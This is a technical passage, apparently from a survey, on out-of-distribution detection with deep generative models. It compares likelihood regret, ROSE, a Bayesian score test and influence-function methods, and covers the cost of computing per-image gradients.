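An infinite likelihood also doesn't identify a single model. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) proves that when data lie on a thin surface, the likelihood can diverge as a sequence of models approaches almost any distribution on that surface, right or wrong. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) illustrates this with data that have a single peak along a curve. The likelihood diverges for one sequence of models that approaches a distribution with two peaks and for another that approaches one with three. Refitting to one image leaves at least as much freedom, because the density can concentrate along any curve through that image.

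### Discrete pixels and the shared ceiling

PixelCNN and many VAEs treat a pixel value as one of 256 categories. The likelihood of an image is then a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the log-likelihood cannot exceed 0. Mattei and Frellsen show this for pixels with two values. They also show that if a Gaussian VAE's variance is constrained to be at least $\xi$ in every direction, the log-density of one image is at most $-\tfrac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\xi)$.

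A ceiling removes the infinities, but it is the same for every image. To reach it, a decoder can ignore its code and put nearly all its probability on the observed value of each pixel, whatever those values happen to be. Mattei and Frellsen prove that a sufficiently flexible decoder can get as close as one likes to the best likelihood that any mixture of its output distributions could achieve. With a single input, that best likelihood is the ceiling itself. If $C$ is the ceiling, a complete refit gives

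$$S_{LR} \to 2\big(C - \ell(\theta_0)\big).$$

Only $\ell(\theta_0)$ varies between images, so the statistic ranks them exactly as the negative log-likelihood does. With unlimited computing, refitting a flexible enough network to every image would produce the same detector that Nalisnick and colleagues had already shown to fail.

The weights that reach the ceiling are usually also infinite. Suppose the trained model gives the observed colour of a single black-or-white pixel a probability of one half. Let $a$ be the log-odds of that colour, so that $a = 0$ in the trained model. Refitting increases $a$ without limit. As $a$ grows, the likelihood ratio statistic rises towards $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39. The Wald statistic peaks at 0.44 near $a = 2.4$, then falls towards zero, which is the Hauck–Donner effect again. The gradient statistic is $a/2$, so it grows without limit, while the score statistic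 is 1 and needs no refit.

### Stopping after a few steps

A developer could avoid the extremes by starting at $\theta_0$ and taking only a few gradient steps. Bergamin and colleagues did not explain why their few-step updates were so unstable, but a two-dimensional quadratic hill shows one way this can happen.

When the log-likelihood curves much more sharply in one direction than in another, a step size small enough for the sharp direction is much too small for the flat one. Suppose the curvatures are 1,000 and 1. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to the maximum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.001$, the optimiser reaches the maximum in the sharp direction in one step, but after 100 steps it has covered less than a tenth of the distance in the flat one. With $\eta = 0.0021$, it overshoots by more each time in the sharp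 direction, and after 100 steps it is about 14,000 times as far from the maximum in that direction as when it started.

The stopping point can also change which image the detector ranks as more unusual. Suppose image A could gain 10 units of log-likelihood, all in the sharp direction, and image B could gain 30, all in the flat direction. With $\eta = 0.001$, A has gained 10 after 100 steps and B about 5. After 1,000 steps, A still has 10 and B has about 26. The detector ranks A as more unusual if it stops before roughly step 200, and B if it stops later.

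Refitting is less stable in real networks, because the log-likelihood curves upward in some directions and the optimiser can diverge along them at any step size. With optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, the result still depends on the settings, but in a different way.

In ordinary training, developers can choose when to stop by watching the likelihood of held-out data, but a single test image has no held-out data. A fixed recipe, say 100 steps at one learning rate, can still make a usable detector, because calibration controls the false alarm rate of any OOD score. But the score then measures how much the likelihood rises under that recipe, which may have little to do with the maximum likelihood the model could reach.

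### One optimisation per image

Each refitting step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Refitting also makes it harder to process images in batches. Normally 64 images can go through the same weights together, but refitting to each image separately needs 64 copies of whatever weights are changing. Adam, the usual optimiser, also stores two running averages for each of those weights.

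The time needed to refit a small model is tolerable. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, took less than 0.3 seconds per image on average to refit part of a VAE. At 0.3 seconds each, 5,000 calibration images take 25 minutes and a million test images take about three and a half days. Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2022), in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, object that the method is too slow for systems that must judge millions of inputs as they arrive.

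### Likelihood regret

A generative model can easily overfit a single image, so for each test image Xiao and colleagues refitted only the VAE's encoder, which chooses the latent code.

1. Estimate the image's log-likelihood with the trained VAE.
2. Freeze the decoder.
3. Adjust the encoder's weights to raise the lower bound on the log-likelihood of this image alone, using 100 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001.
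4. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoder. The gain is the OOD score, which Xiao and colleagues call likelihood regret.

A variant keeps the encoder's weights fixed and takes 300 steps, at the same learning rate, to adjust the mean and variance that the encoder produced for the image. The codes have 100 dimensions, so this variant changes about 200 numbers instead of a whole network.

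The reasoning sounds like that behind the likelihood ratio statistic, because refitting should improve the fit less for an image similar to the training data than for an unfamiliar one. Xiao and colleagues describe the score as a log ratio of likelihoods. However, the decoder and the fixed prior over codes fully determine the distribution $p_\theta$, and the refitting changes neither, so the refitted VAE would generate the same images with the same probabilities.

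What changes is the quality of the lower bound. For an encoder that assigns the distribution $q(z \mid x)$ to the codes for $x$, the bound is

$$\text{bound}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - KL\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x)\big),$$

where $p_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the true distribution of codes given the image. With the decoder frozen, $\log p_\theta(x)$ is a constant. Any gain in the bound therefore comes from a smaller $KL$ term, meaning that the encoder has found a better description of which codes could have produced the image. The gain can never exceed the gap between the original bound and the true log-likelihood.

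The first and last steps estimate the log-likelihood with a tighter bound that averages over several sampled codes. As the number of samples grows, this bound approaches $\log p_\theta(x)$ whichever encoder supplies the codes. So if the likelihood were computed exactly, every image would have a regret of zero. Likelihood regret measures how poorly the trained encoder handles an image and is not the likelihood ratio statistic for $\theta$. It can still be a good OOD score, since the encoder was not trained on unfamiliar images.

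Xiao and colleagues tested refitting on 5,000 in-distribution and 5,000 OOD images in each comparison. For a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, with MNIST as the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 0.201 with plain likelihood to 0.988 with the encoder refitted. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data, it rose from 0.193 to 0.875. Adjusting only the mean and variance gave 0.967 and 0.843.

That last difference shows how much the optimisation settings matter. If both searches reached their optimum, adjusting the mean and variance directly would gain at least as much as adjusting the encoder, because the encoder's only output is a mean and variance. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the encoder's weights limit the gain more for ordinary images. The learning rate may also contribute. Adam typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so 300 steps at 0.0001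 move each parameter by about 0.03 at most, which may be too little to reach the optimum.

Likelihood regret detects some OOD data poorly even with the decoder frozen. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was only 0.714 against CelebA, which contains faces, and 0.691 against LSUN, which contains photographs of rooms and buildings. Against SVHN, it dropped to 0.79 when the VAE had four times as many channels in each layer. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that scores designed to repair likelihood often do worse than likelihood where likelihood already works. For example, when Xiao and colleagues trained on SVHN and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, plain likelihood reached 0.982 and the encoder version of likelihood regret reached 0.924.

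### Refitting the decoder too

To check that the method worked because the decoder was frozen, Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with both the encoder and decoder free to change. This is much closer to a true refit of $\theta$. The table gives AUROCs. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, "noise" means random pixel values, and "constant" means images of a single colour.

| Trained on | OOD images | Plain likelihood | Refit encoder only | Refit encoder and decoder |
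|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.124 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.731 | 0.994 | 0.495 |
| FashionMNIST | Constant | 0.928 | 1 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | Noise | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.195 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.468 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.488 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 0.258 | 0.974 | 0.322 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 1 | 0.994 | 0.002 |

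Xiao and colleagues say the fuller refit fails because it can overfit any image, OOD or not. Overfitting would explain a loss of signal, with an AUROC near 0.5, but not an AUROC as low as 0.124 or 0.195.

The shared ceiling could explain this failure. This VAE uses 256 categories per pixel, so no image's log-likelihood can exceed 0, and the images that start furthest below that ceiling have the most to gain from refitting. CIFAR-10 photographs start at 4.12 bits per dimension on average and house numbers at 3.63. If both reached 0, the photographs would gain about 1,500 bits more per image, and the detector would flag them as out-of-distribution. The last column should then resemble the plain likelihood column. For the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the two columns agree to within 0.07 in every row except noise. They agree less closely for FashionMNIST, particularly in the KMNIST row.

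Noise does not fit this explanation. It starts at 5.98 bits per dimension under the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, further from the ceiling than anything else in the table, so a complete refit would give it the largest gain and an AUROC near 1. Instead it gained less than almost every ordinary photograph. The refits of noise must have stopped far short of the ceiling, probably because random pixels have no pattern that would let a few gradient steps improve many of them at once, as they can in a patch of smooth sky. The refits of the other images may have been incomplete too, so the shared ceiling is probably only part of the explanation. Noise is also about the easiest OOD input to detect, and plain likelihood detects it perfectly with this VAE.

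*The Tilted Variational Autoencoder* (Floto, Kremer and Nica, 2023), a later paper, seems to contradict the ablation. It describes computing likelihood regret with 100 steps of gradient descent on "all model parameters", yet reports AUROCs of 0.999 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.912 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Its different architecture might explain some of this, but it also reports 0.998 and 0.994 on noise, where Xiao and colleagues got 0.001 and 0.002 when they let the decoder change. The most likely explanation is that Floto and colleagues adjusted only the encoder and described the procedure imprecisely.

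### How other methods restrain the fit

Floto and colleagues proposed a test called Will-It-Move, which does change the decoder. It fine-tunes the VAE on training images and unknown images together. The objective keeps the training images' codes where they are and pulls the unknown images' codes towards a different region. If an unknown image resembles the training data, its code should move little because the training images, which count ten times as much in the objective, hold it in place. The codes of OOD images should move easily. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.991.

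However, the test evaluates images in batches. Each batch had 256 training images, 256 in-distribution test images and 256 OOD images, so half of the unknown images were OOD. A hospital might see one OOD scan in a thousand, and these results do not show whether a single OOD image would move as readily.

No OOD detector from 2025 or 2026 appears to refit a generative model's weights to each input. Methods for related tasks do adapt a model at test time, and they show what is needed to control the adaptation.

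*T-LoRA* (2025) fine-tunes a diffusion model on one picture of an object so that it can generate new pictures of that object. The standard method, LoRA, already limits the fit by allowing only low-rank changes to the weight matrices, so it has far fewer numbers to adjust. It still overfits, and can memorise irrelevant details of the picture before it has learned the object. After 200 training steps on a picture of a cat, for example, one generated image included a flower from the training picture, but the cat was still wrong. Stopping sooner would not have produced a good fit here. *T-LoRA* tightens the limit at the noisiest diffusion steps and overfits much less, though it usually needs somewhat longer training.

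*DEDCA* (2026) adapts a detector of AI-generated images, which is not itself a generative model, to each incoming batch. It takes a set number of gradient steps per batch and keeps a frozen copy of the original detector as an anchor, because the adapted one can otherwise drift too far from it. The adapted weights carry over to the next batch, so the verdict on an image can depend on which images came before it. That would be a problem for a hypothesis test, whose calibration assumes the null hypothesis stays fixed at $\theta_0$.

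*Anomalies by Synthesis* (2025) uses a trained diffusion model to find unfamiliar objects in pictures from off-road vehicles. It steers the model to generate an edited version of each picture, then uses that version to find the pixels that do not belong. This still takes computation for every input, but the model cannot overfit the picture because its weights never change.

Likelihood regret limits refitting by optimising only the encoder of a VAE, which can change without altering the model's distribution $p_\theta$. An autoregressive model or a normalising flow has no such part, since all its weights help to determine $p_\theta$. Xiao and colleagues thought that their score could extend to other models if someone found a suitable part to optimise. Otherwise, the developer has to limit the refitting another way, such as by capping the number of steps, restricting the rank of the update or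 giving the training data some weight, and has no OOD examples to help set that limit.

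## How one gradient stands in for a refit

The score statistic estimates how much a refit would raise the log-likelihood, using only the slope and typical curvature at the trained parameters. The estimate is poor for a refit to the new image alone, but much better for a refit to the training data with the new image added. Two research groups derived nearly the same statistic from this second kind of refit in 2021.

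### From the likelihood ratio to the score statistic

Let $g = \nabla\ell(\theta_0)$ be the score of the new image at the trained parameters, and let $\delta$ be a change to those parameters. To second order, the log-likelihood after the change is

$$\ell(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx \ell(\theta_0) + g^\top\delta - \tfrac12\,\delta^\top J\,\delta,$$

where $J = -\nabla^2\ell(\theta_0)$ is the curvature of this image's own log-likelihood. Computing $J$ for every image would be expensive, and the quadratic has no maximum if $J$ is negative in some direction. The Fisher information $I = I(\theta_0)$, the average of $J$ over the model's own images, avoids both problems.

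With $I$ in place of $J$, the slope of the quadratic is $g - I\delta$. Setting this to zero gives the step to the top, and putting the step back into the quadratic gives the gain:

$$\delta^* = I^{-1}g, \qquad \ell(\theta_0+\delta^*) - \ell(\theta_0) \approx \tfrac12\, g^\top I^{-1} g.$$

The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the gain, so it becomes the score statistic, $g^\top I^{-1}g$. The Wald and gradient statistics also become the score statistic if one substitutes $\delta^*$ for $\hat\theta - \theta_0$ and evaluates the information at $\theta_0$.

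### Where the approximation fails for a single image

The quadratic approximates the log-likelihood well only near $\theta_0$, and an OOD input may require a long step. In example B, where only the variance is free, the score at $x = 3$ is 4 and the Fisher information is one half, so the step is 8. This takes the variance from 1 to exactly the refitted value of 9, but the quadratic gives a doubled gain of 32, while the true value is 5.80.

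Replacing $J$ with $I$ is a separate source of error, because an OOD input's own curvature may be far from the average. At $x = 3$ the curvature is 8.5, which is 17 times the Fisher information. Using that curvature instead would make the estimate of the doubled gain too low, at $16/8.5$, or about 1.9.

In a deep network, the quadratic approximation can predict an impossibly large gain from refitting. Suppose a model with categorical pixels has a million parameters and an invertible Fisher information matrix. The score statistic then averages one million on the model's own images, so the quadratic predicts an average gain of 500,000 natural-log units (nats), or about 720,000 bits. The VAE that Xiao and colleagues trained needs only about 12,700 bits for an average CIFAR-10 photograph, and no refit could gain more than that on average, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

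The inverse of the Fisher information matrix may also not exist. Bergamin and colleagues point out that it requires an identifiable model, meaning that different parameter values always give different distributions, and deep generative models usually lack this property. If the weights can change in some direction without changing the distribution, the Fisher information is zero in that direction and the formula for $\delta^*$ does not determine a step.

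Bergamin and colleagues describe an out-of-distribution input that the score statistic misses even though every approximation is exact. The model is a normal distribution in a large number of dimensions $D$, with a learned mean of 0 and a fixed variance of 1, and the input is the zero vector. Samples from the model have length close to $\sqrt D$, so the zero vector is extremely unusual, yet its score is zero. Refitting the model would miss it too, because the mean already fits the input perfectly and the variance can't shrink.

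Perfectly approximating a complete refit would not be desirable, because a flexible model's likelihood ratio statistic is either infinite or no better than plain likelihood. If the score statistic detects OOD inputs that likelihood misses, it must measure something else.

### Adding the image to the training set

It is more useful to ask how far the trained parameters would move if the new image were added to the training data. Dauncey and colleagues motivate their gradient-based detector with the same idea from linear regression. If a statistician adds an outlier to the data and refits the line, the outlier pulls the line towards itself more than an ordinary point would.

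With $N$ training images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and a new image $\tilde x$, the enlarged problem is to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i) + \log p_\theta(\tilde x).$$

If training reached a maximum, the gradients of the $N$ training images add up to zero at $\theta_0$, so the slope of the new objective is just $g$. The curvature is about $NI$ from the training images plus $J$ from the new one. The step is therefore

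$$\delta_N = (NI + J)^{-1}g \approx \tfrac1N\, I^{-1}g.$$

This step is the earlier one divided by $N$. If $S_S$ is the score statistic, the new image's log-likelihood rises by about $S_S/N$, the training images' combined log-likelihood falls by $S_S/(2N)$, and the total rises by $S_S/(2N)$. Ranking images by any of these three amounts gives the same order as ranking them by the score statistic.

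Example B shows how much the approximation improves with 50,000 training values, the number of training photographs in CIFAR-10. The values have an average square of 1. Adding $x = 3$ and refitting moves the variance from 1 to 1.00016. The table compares the score statistic with 50,000 times the exact gain in the new value's log-likelihood.

| New value | Likelihood ratio, refit to the new value alone | 50,000 × gain, refit to the enlarged data | Score statistic |
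|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 3$ | 5.80 | 31.99 | 32 |
| $x = 0.1$ | 3.62 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The approach also works in example C, where the mean and variance are both free and the likelihood of a single value has no maximum. When the refit includes the training data, the variance can't shrink to zero around the new value without making the other 50,000 values nearly impossible. At $x = 3$ the scaled gain is about 41, the same as the score statistic.

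The protection is only local in a more flexible model. A Gaussian VAE can assign arbitrarily high density to one image while the rest of its distribution covers the training data, so the enlarged objective may have no global maximum. The short step describes the nearest local maximum, where an optimiser starting from $\theta_0$ with a small enough step size would probably end up.

A large $N$ alone does not justify dropping $J$. Suppose $J$ were close to $gg^\top$, this image's contribution to the Fisher information. The image's curvature along the step would then be $S_S$ times the average, which is negligible only if $S_S$ is much smaller than $N$. In the million-parameter model, $S_S$ is about a million for ordinary images, so with 50,000 training images, dropping $J$ would overstate the gain. Keeping $J$ would change the total gain to $S_S/(2(N+S_S))$. This still rises with $S_S$, so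 dropping $J$ would not change the ranking of images, even though the predicted gains would be wrong.

### ROSE

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, set out to avoid the per-image optimisation in likelihood regret. They define $\theta_1$ as the best parameters for the training set plus the test image, and they start from the difference in log posterior probability between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_0$. With a uniform prior, this is the total gain in the enlarged problem. They expand it to second order, solve for the best step, drop the test image's own curvature and ignore constant factors, which leaves

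$$g^\top F^{-1} g.$$

Here $F$ is the average of $\nabla\log p_\theta(x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(x)^\top$ over training images. The Fisher information in the score statistic is the same average over images drawn from the model, so the two matrices agree if the model matches the training distribution.

The detector built on this formula, ROSE (short for "robust out-of-distribution detection score"), works one layer at a time:

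1. Before testing, estimate $F$ for each layer separately, and record the mean and standard deviation of that layer's $g^\top F^{-1}g$ over training images.
2. For a new image, run one backward pass to get the gradients of all the layers, and compute $g^\top F^{-1}g$ for each layer.
3. Subtract the layer's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Set negative values to zero and take the largest value over the layers as the OOD score.

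The layers' raw values need normalising because they differ greatly in scale. With an exact Fisher matrix, a layer's average value equals its number of parameters, so a plain sum would mostly reflect the largest layers. Because the detector takes the maximum, it flags an image that would change any single layer unusually much. An image that would change every layer slightly more than normal could have a high total score statistic but a modest ROSE value.

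The choice of layers also affects the result. For Glow, Choi and colleagues used only the layers that mix colour channels (invertible 1×1 convolutions). With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 0.940 against SVHN, and on every OOD dataset they tried it did better than using all the convolutional layers. But with a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, ROSE reached only 0.562 against MNIST with the 1×1 layers, compared with 0.733 with all the convolutional layers. A developer without OOD examples would not know which set of layers to use.

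### The locally most powerful Bayesian test

Kim, Shin and Kim (2021), in *Locally Most Powerful Bayesian Test for Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Generative Models*, define the alternative parameters in the same way, as the best fit to the training set plus the test image. They estimate them with a formula from influence functions, a technique for predicting how a trained model would change if its training data changed slightly:

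$$\tilde\theta = \theta_0 + \tfrac1N H^{-1}g.$$

$H$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the average training loss at $\theta_0$. The OOD score is the log-likelihood of the test image at $\tilde\theta$ minus its log-likelihood at $\theta_0$.

This method computes new weights for the model in one step, rather than searching for them, and then runs the image through the model again. To first order, its score is $g^\top H^{-1}g/N$, the same quadratic form as in the score test but with the training Hessian in place of the Fisher information.

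Unlike the Fisher information, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues (curvatures along its principal directions). Kim and colleagues computed the Hessian's eigenvalues for a VAE and a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and found that most were near zero and some were negative. A negative eigenvalue means that the training loss curves downward in that direction, so the trained parameters are not at a minimum. The formula would then give a step the wrong way along that direction and subtract from the OOD score.

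Kim and colleagues therefore kept only the directions with the largest eigenvalues, 30 for the VAE, which has about 1.4 million parameters, and 20 for Glow. This changes the statistic more than one might expect from a low-rank approximation. The inverse divides by the eigenvalue, so the approximation drops the directions with small positive eigenvalues, which would have the most weight in the full formula.

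Kim and colleagues already reached an AUROC of 0.913 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with fewer than ten directions, and the AUROC peaked at 30 directions. They suggest that adding more did not help because moving along the low-curvature directions hardly changes the model's output and mostly adds noise. Because they tested different numbers of directions on this same pair of datasets, the peak value may be slightly optimistic.

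### The optimality proof

The test's name refers to a claim of optimality. In *Uniformly most powerful Bayesian tests*, Johnson (2013) looked for the alternative hypothesis that makes the Bayes factor most likely to exceed a chosen threshold, whatever the true parameter is. For two fixed parameter values, the Bayes factor is the ratio of their likelihoods. A general method for finding this alternative exists only for one-parameter exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the normal with known variance. Kim and colleagues adapted the definition to deep models by comparing only alternatives within a small distance of $\theta_0$, and claimed that $\tilde\theta$ is the best of these when the training set is large.

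The proof expands the test image's log-likelihood to second order around $\theta_0$, finds the maximum of the quadratic at $\theta_0 + H^{-1}g$, and then divides the step by $N$ to keep it within the small distance. The proof has several gaps.

The expansion uses $H$, the average curvature over the training images, where it should use the test image's own curvature. For an OOD image, there is no reason to expect the two curvatures to be close. In example B, they differ by a factor of 17 at $x = 3$ and have opposite signs at $x = 0.1$.

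A shortened step also no longer maximizes the Bayes factor. The quadratic keeps rising until the full step, so a slightly longer step in the same direction gives a larger Bayes factor and may still lie within the permitted distance.

Part of the argument can be repaired by staying very close to $\theta_0$, where the curvature term is negligible and the gain is $g^\top\delta$. The best direction depends on how we measure the length of a step. With ordinary distance, it is the gradient $g$, and the gain is proportional to its length. If the length is $\sqrt{\delta^\top I\delta}$, which measures how much the model's distribution changes, the best direction is $I^{-1}g$ and the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{S_S}$. So the score statistic ranks images by the largest gain available from a small change to the distribution.

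Meeting this definition still does not make the test optimal for detection. The definition requires a high probability of crossing the threshold under every true parameter, including $\theta_0$, so false alarms count in a test's favor along with correct detections. A classical most powerful test has the highest detection rate for a given false alarm rate. Kim and colleagues also choose the alternative after seeing the image. Without the limit on distance, the best such choice would be $\hat\theta$, which gives the likelihood ratio statistic again. The support for their test comes from its experimental results.

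### Accuracy and speed against likelihood regret

In the VAE experiments, both groups used only the encoder's weights. The encoder does not affect the distribution $p_\theta$, so neither method computes the generative model's score statistic there. Instead, they take the gradient of the lower bound on the log-likelihood, and the quadratic form estimates how much the bound would rise if the encoder adapted. Likelihood regret measures the same kind of improvement with 100 optimisation steps, so comparing it with the quadratic form is a fair test of whether one gradient can replace a refit.

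The table gives AUROCs for VAEs trained on CIFAR-10. Each method appears beside the likelihood regret figures from the same paper.

| OOD images | ROSE | Likelihood regret beside ROSE | Bayesian test | Likelihood regret beside the Bayesian test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.907 | 0.953 | 0.931 | 0.875 |
| CelebA | 0.778 | 0.682 | 0.783 | 0.714 |
| MNIST | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
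| Constant | 0.973 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.994 |

The two papers report different results on SVHN. Likelihood regret, the method that refits, beats ROSE by 0.046 in the first paper and loses to the Bayesian test by 0.056 in the second, mainly because its own score drops from 0.953 in the first to 0.875 in the second.

Choi and colleagues ran likelihood regret on their own VAE, which has 200-dimensional codes where Xiao and colleagues used 100. Plain likelihood also has a different AUROC against SVHN on this VAE, 0.081 instead of 0.193. The 0.953 is higher than the 0.79 to 0.875 that Xiao and colleagues found when they varied the width of their VAE.

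Kim and colleagues say they re-implemented likelihood regret and averaged over five runs. Yet all six of their values match those of Xiao and colleagues to three decimal places, even though Kim and colleagues' supplementary material describes a VAE with half as many channels in its first layer. The figures most likely come from Xiao and colleagues' paper. If so, the 0.931 and the 0.875 belong to different VAEs, and the difference between them is weak evidence about the methods.

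The comparison in Choi and colleagues' paper is therefore more informative. On the same VAE, the refit, likelihood regret, was better on SVHN and ROSE was better on CelebA. On a mixture of ten OOD datasets they were practically level, at 0.918 for ROSE and 0.913 for likelihood regret. These differences are small compared with the effect of changing the model. When Choi and colleagues varied the width of the VAE, ROSE's AUROC on SVHN ranged from 0.809 to 0.907, and it was highest at the width they used in their main results.

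Glow could provide a more direct test, because changing its weights does change $p_\theta$. Kim and colleagues refitted a trained Glow to each image for 100 steps and report AUROCs of 0.839 on SVHN and 0.531 on CelebA, against 0.967 and 0.786 for the Bayesian test. The gap favors the one-step method, but the refitting figures are doubtful. For models trained on CIFAR-100, the likelihood regret values listed for Glow are identical to those for the VAE on all six OOD datasets, which would almost never happen by chance with two such different models.

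The evidence on speed is clearer. On one graphics card, ROSE was 44 times as fast as likelihood regret, processing about 110 images per second against about 2.5. The Bayesian test was less than three times as fast as likelihood regret, taking 0.11 seconds per image against 0.30. ROSE's advantage is larger partly because it stops once it has the quadratic form, while the Bayesian test goes on to build new weights and compute the likelihood again. Scores that need only likelihoods took about 0.013 seconds per image in the same experiments.

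### Self-influence

Machine learning researchers also apply the same quadratic form to images that were in the training set. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard derivation. Removing one training example changes the trained parameters by approximately $H^{-1}\nabla L/N$, where $L$ is the loss on that example. Adding an example reverses the sign, which gives the step that Kim and colleagues use. Multiplying the parameter change by another example's gradient predicts the effect on that example's loss.

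If both gradients come from the same example, the result is that example's self-influence, $g^\top H^{-1}g$ up to the factor $1/N$. *DiffInf* (2026) uses self-influence to find faulty labels in face photograph datasets. Examples that fit the rest of the data tend to have small gradients and low self-influence, while mislabelled or inconsistent ones have high self-influence. The score statistic is the self-influence of an image the model has never seen, with the Fisher information in place of the Hessian.

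*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes a common memorisation score as a form of self-influence. This memorisation score measures how much more likely a model is to label an example correctly if that example was in its training set. By analogy, a high score statistic means that training on the new image could teach the model a lot about it that the existing training images did not. New images are in one way easier to judge than training images, because the model has not already been fitted to them. A large network may fit a mislabelled training example so well that the example's gradient becomes small.

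This connection matters because researchers have checked influence estimates against actual retraining. Bae and colleagues found good agreement for logistic regression and poor agreement for neural networks. They traced the mismatch to five causes:

- Influence functions describe an adjustment from the trained weights, whereas the usual comparison retrains from scratch.
- Damping, a term that makes the Hessian invertible, also holds the weights near their old values.
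- Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so retraining changes the weights even if the data stay the same.
- The formula is a linear approximation.
- Software solves the resulting equations only approximately.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch. The errors from linear approximation and inexact solving were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks. Influence estimates agreed well with a different target, in which the model drops the example while keeping its other predictions close to what they were.

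For OOD detection, that target is arguably the better one, because the detector has to judge how well the image fits the current model, and retraining from scratch would add random variation unrelated to the image. But Bae and colleagues removed training examples. An OOD image may have a much larger gradient than any of those, so their results do not show that the linear approximation is equally accurate for it.

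Hessians that have no inverse are also a problem for influence functions. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) replaces the Hessian with another matrix plus $\lambda$ times the identity matrix. The same damping would make the Fisher information in the score statistic invertible. With a very small $\lambda$, the statistic hardly changes in directions where the Fisher information is well above zero. With a very large $\lambda$, it approaches $\|g\|^2/\lambda$, so it ranks images by the length of the gradient. *DIPBox* (2026) also uses the gradient's length, as a low-compute substitute for self-influence that needs no Hessian.

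## What it takes to compute the score statistic

A detector based on the score statistic does most of its computing before the first new input arrives. Each input then takes about as much computation as one step of a refit. The method is hard to implement because standard software does not return a separate gradient for each image, and the full Fisher information matrix of a large model is too large to store or invert.

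### The algorithm

Bergamin and colleagues give pseudocode for the procedure. Their version keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which has one entry $D_i$ for each weight.

1. Train the model and freeze its weights at $\theta_0$.
2. Go through the training images. For each one, compute the gradient of the log-likelihood, square every entry and update a running average. The final averages are the $D_i$.
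3. Compute the score statistic of every held-out image and save the values.
4. For a new image, run one forward pass to get the log-likelihood and one backward pass to get its gradient $g$.
5. Square each entry of $g$, divide it by $D_i$ and add up the results.
6. Find the fraction of saved values that are at least as large. This fraction is the p-value.

The first three steps happen once. With 50,000 training photographs and 5,000 held-out ones, steps 2 and 3 take 55,000 forward and backward passes, about a tenth more than one round of training. A detector that refits for 100 steps on each photograph needs 500,000 passes just to calibrate on the same held-out set.

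Diffusion models are an exception because their usual lower bound on the log-likelihood sums terms from every denoising step. Dauncey and colleagues used a model with 1,000 steps, and a forward and backward pass through all of them took about a minute per image. They therefore took the gradient of only the term for the last and least noisy step, which needs just one pass through the network. That term depends on a random draw of noise, but averaging over five draws improved detection little or not at all.

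### Gradients for separate images

Graphics cards are fast because they process many images at once. Training can take full advantage of this, since it only needs the average gradient over a batch. A detector needs each image's own gradient, because the gradients of two unusual images could point in opposite directions and cancel out in an average.

The separate gradients are missing because of how software computes the average. Take a fully connected layer, which multiplies its input vector $h$ by a matrix of weights, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the layer's output. For image $j$, the gradient for the weights is the outer product $h_j\delta_j^\top$. For a batch, the software stacks the inputs into a matrix $H$ and the output gradients into a matrix $\Delta$, then computes

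$$H^\top\Delta = \sum_j h_j\delta_j^\top.$$

The matrix multiplication itself sums over images, so the gradient for each image never exists separately in memory. *Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow* (2019) shows this with a small regression on two examples, where TensorFlow returns only the sum of their gradients.

The simplest fix is to process one image at a time, as Bergamin and colleagues did. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, points out that the arithmetic grows at the same rate as for a batch, but the computation runs much more slowly because it gives up the parallelism. He also found a shortcut for the length of the gradient. The squared length of an outer product is the product of two squared lengths:

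$$\lVert h_j\delta_j^\top\rVert^2 = \lVert h_j\rVert^2\,\lVert\delta_j\rVert^2.$$

An ordinary batched backward pass already produces $h_j$ and $\delta_j$ for every image. In a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, the shortcut squares and adds 800 numbers per image instead of 160,000.

A similar shortcut works for a diagonal Fisher matrix. If $D_{kl}$ is the entry for the weight between input $k$ and output $l$, the layer contributes $\sum_{k,l} h_{jk}^2\,\delta_{jl}^2/D_{kl}$ to the statistic. Computing this for a whole batch takes little more than one matrix multiplication on squared values.

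Both shortcuts assume that the layer uses each weight once per image. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its gradient is a sum of many outer products. The length of that gradient no longer splits into two factors. Most image models rely heavily on convolutional layers.

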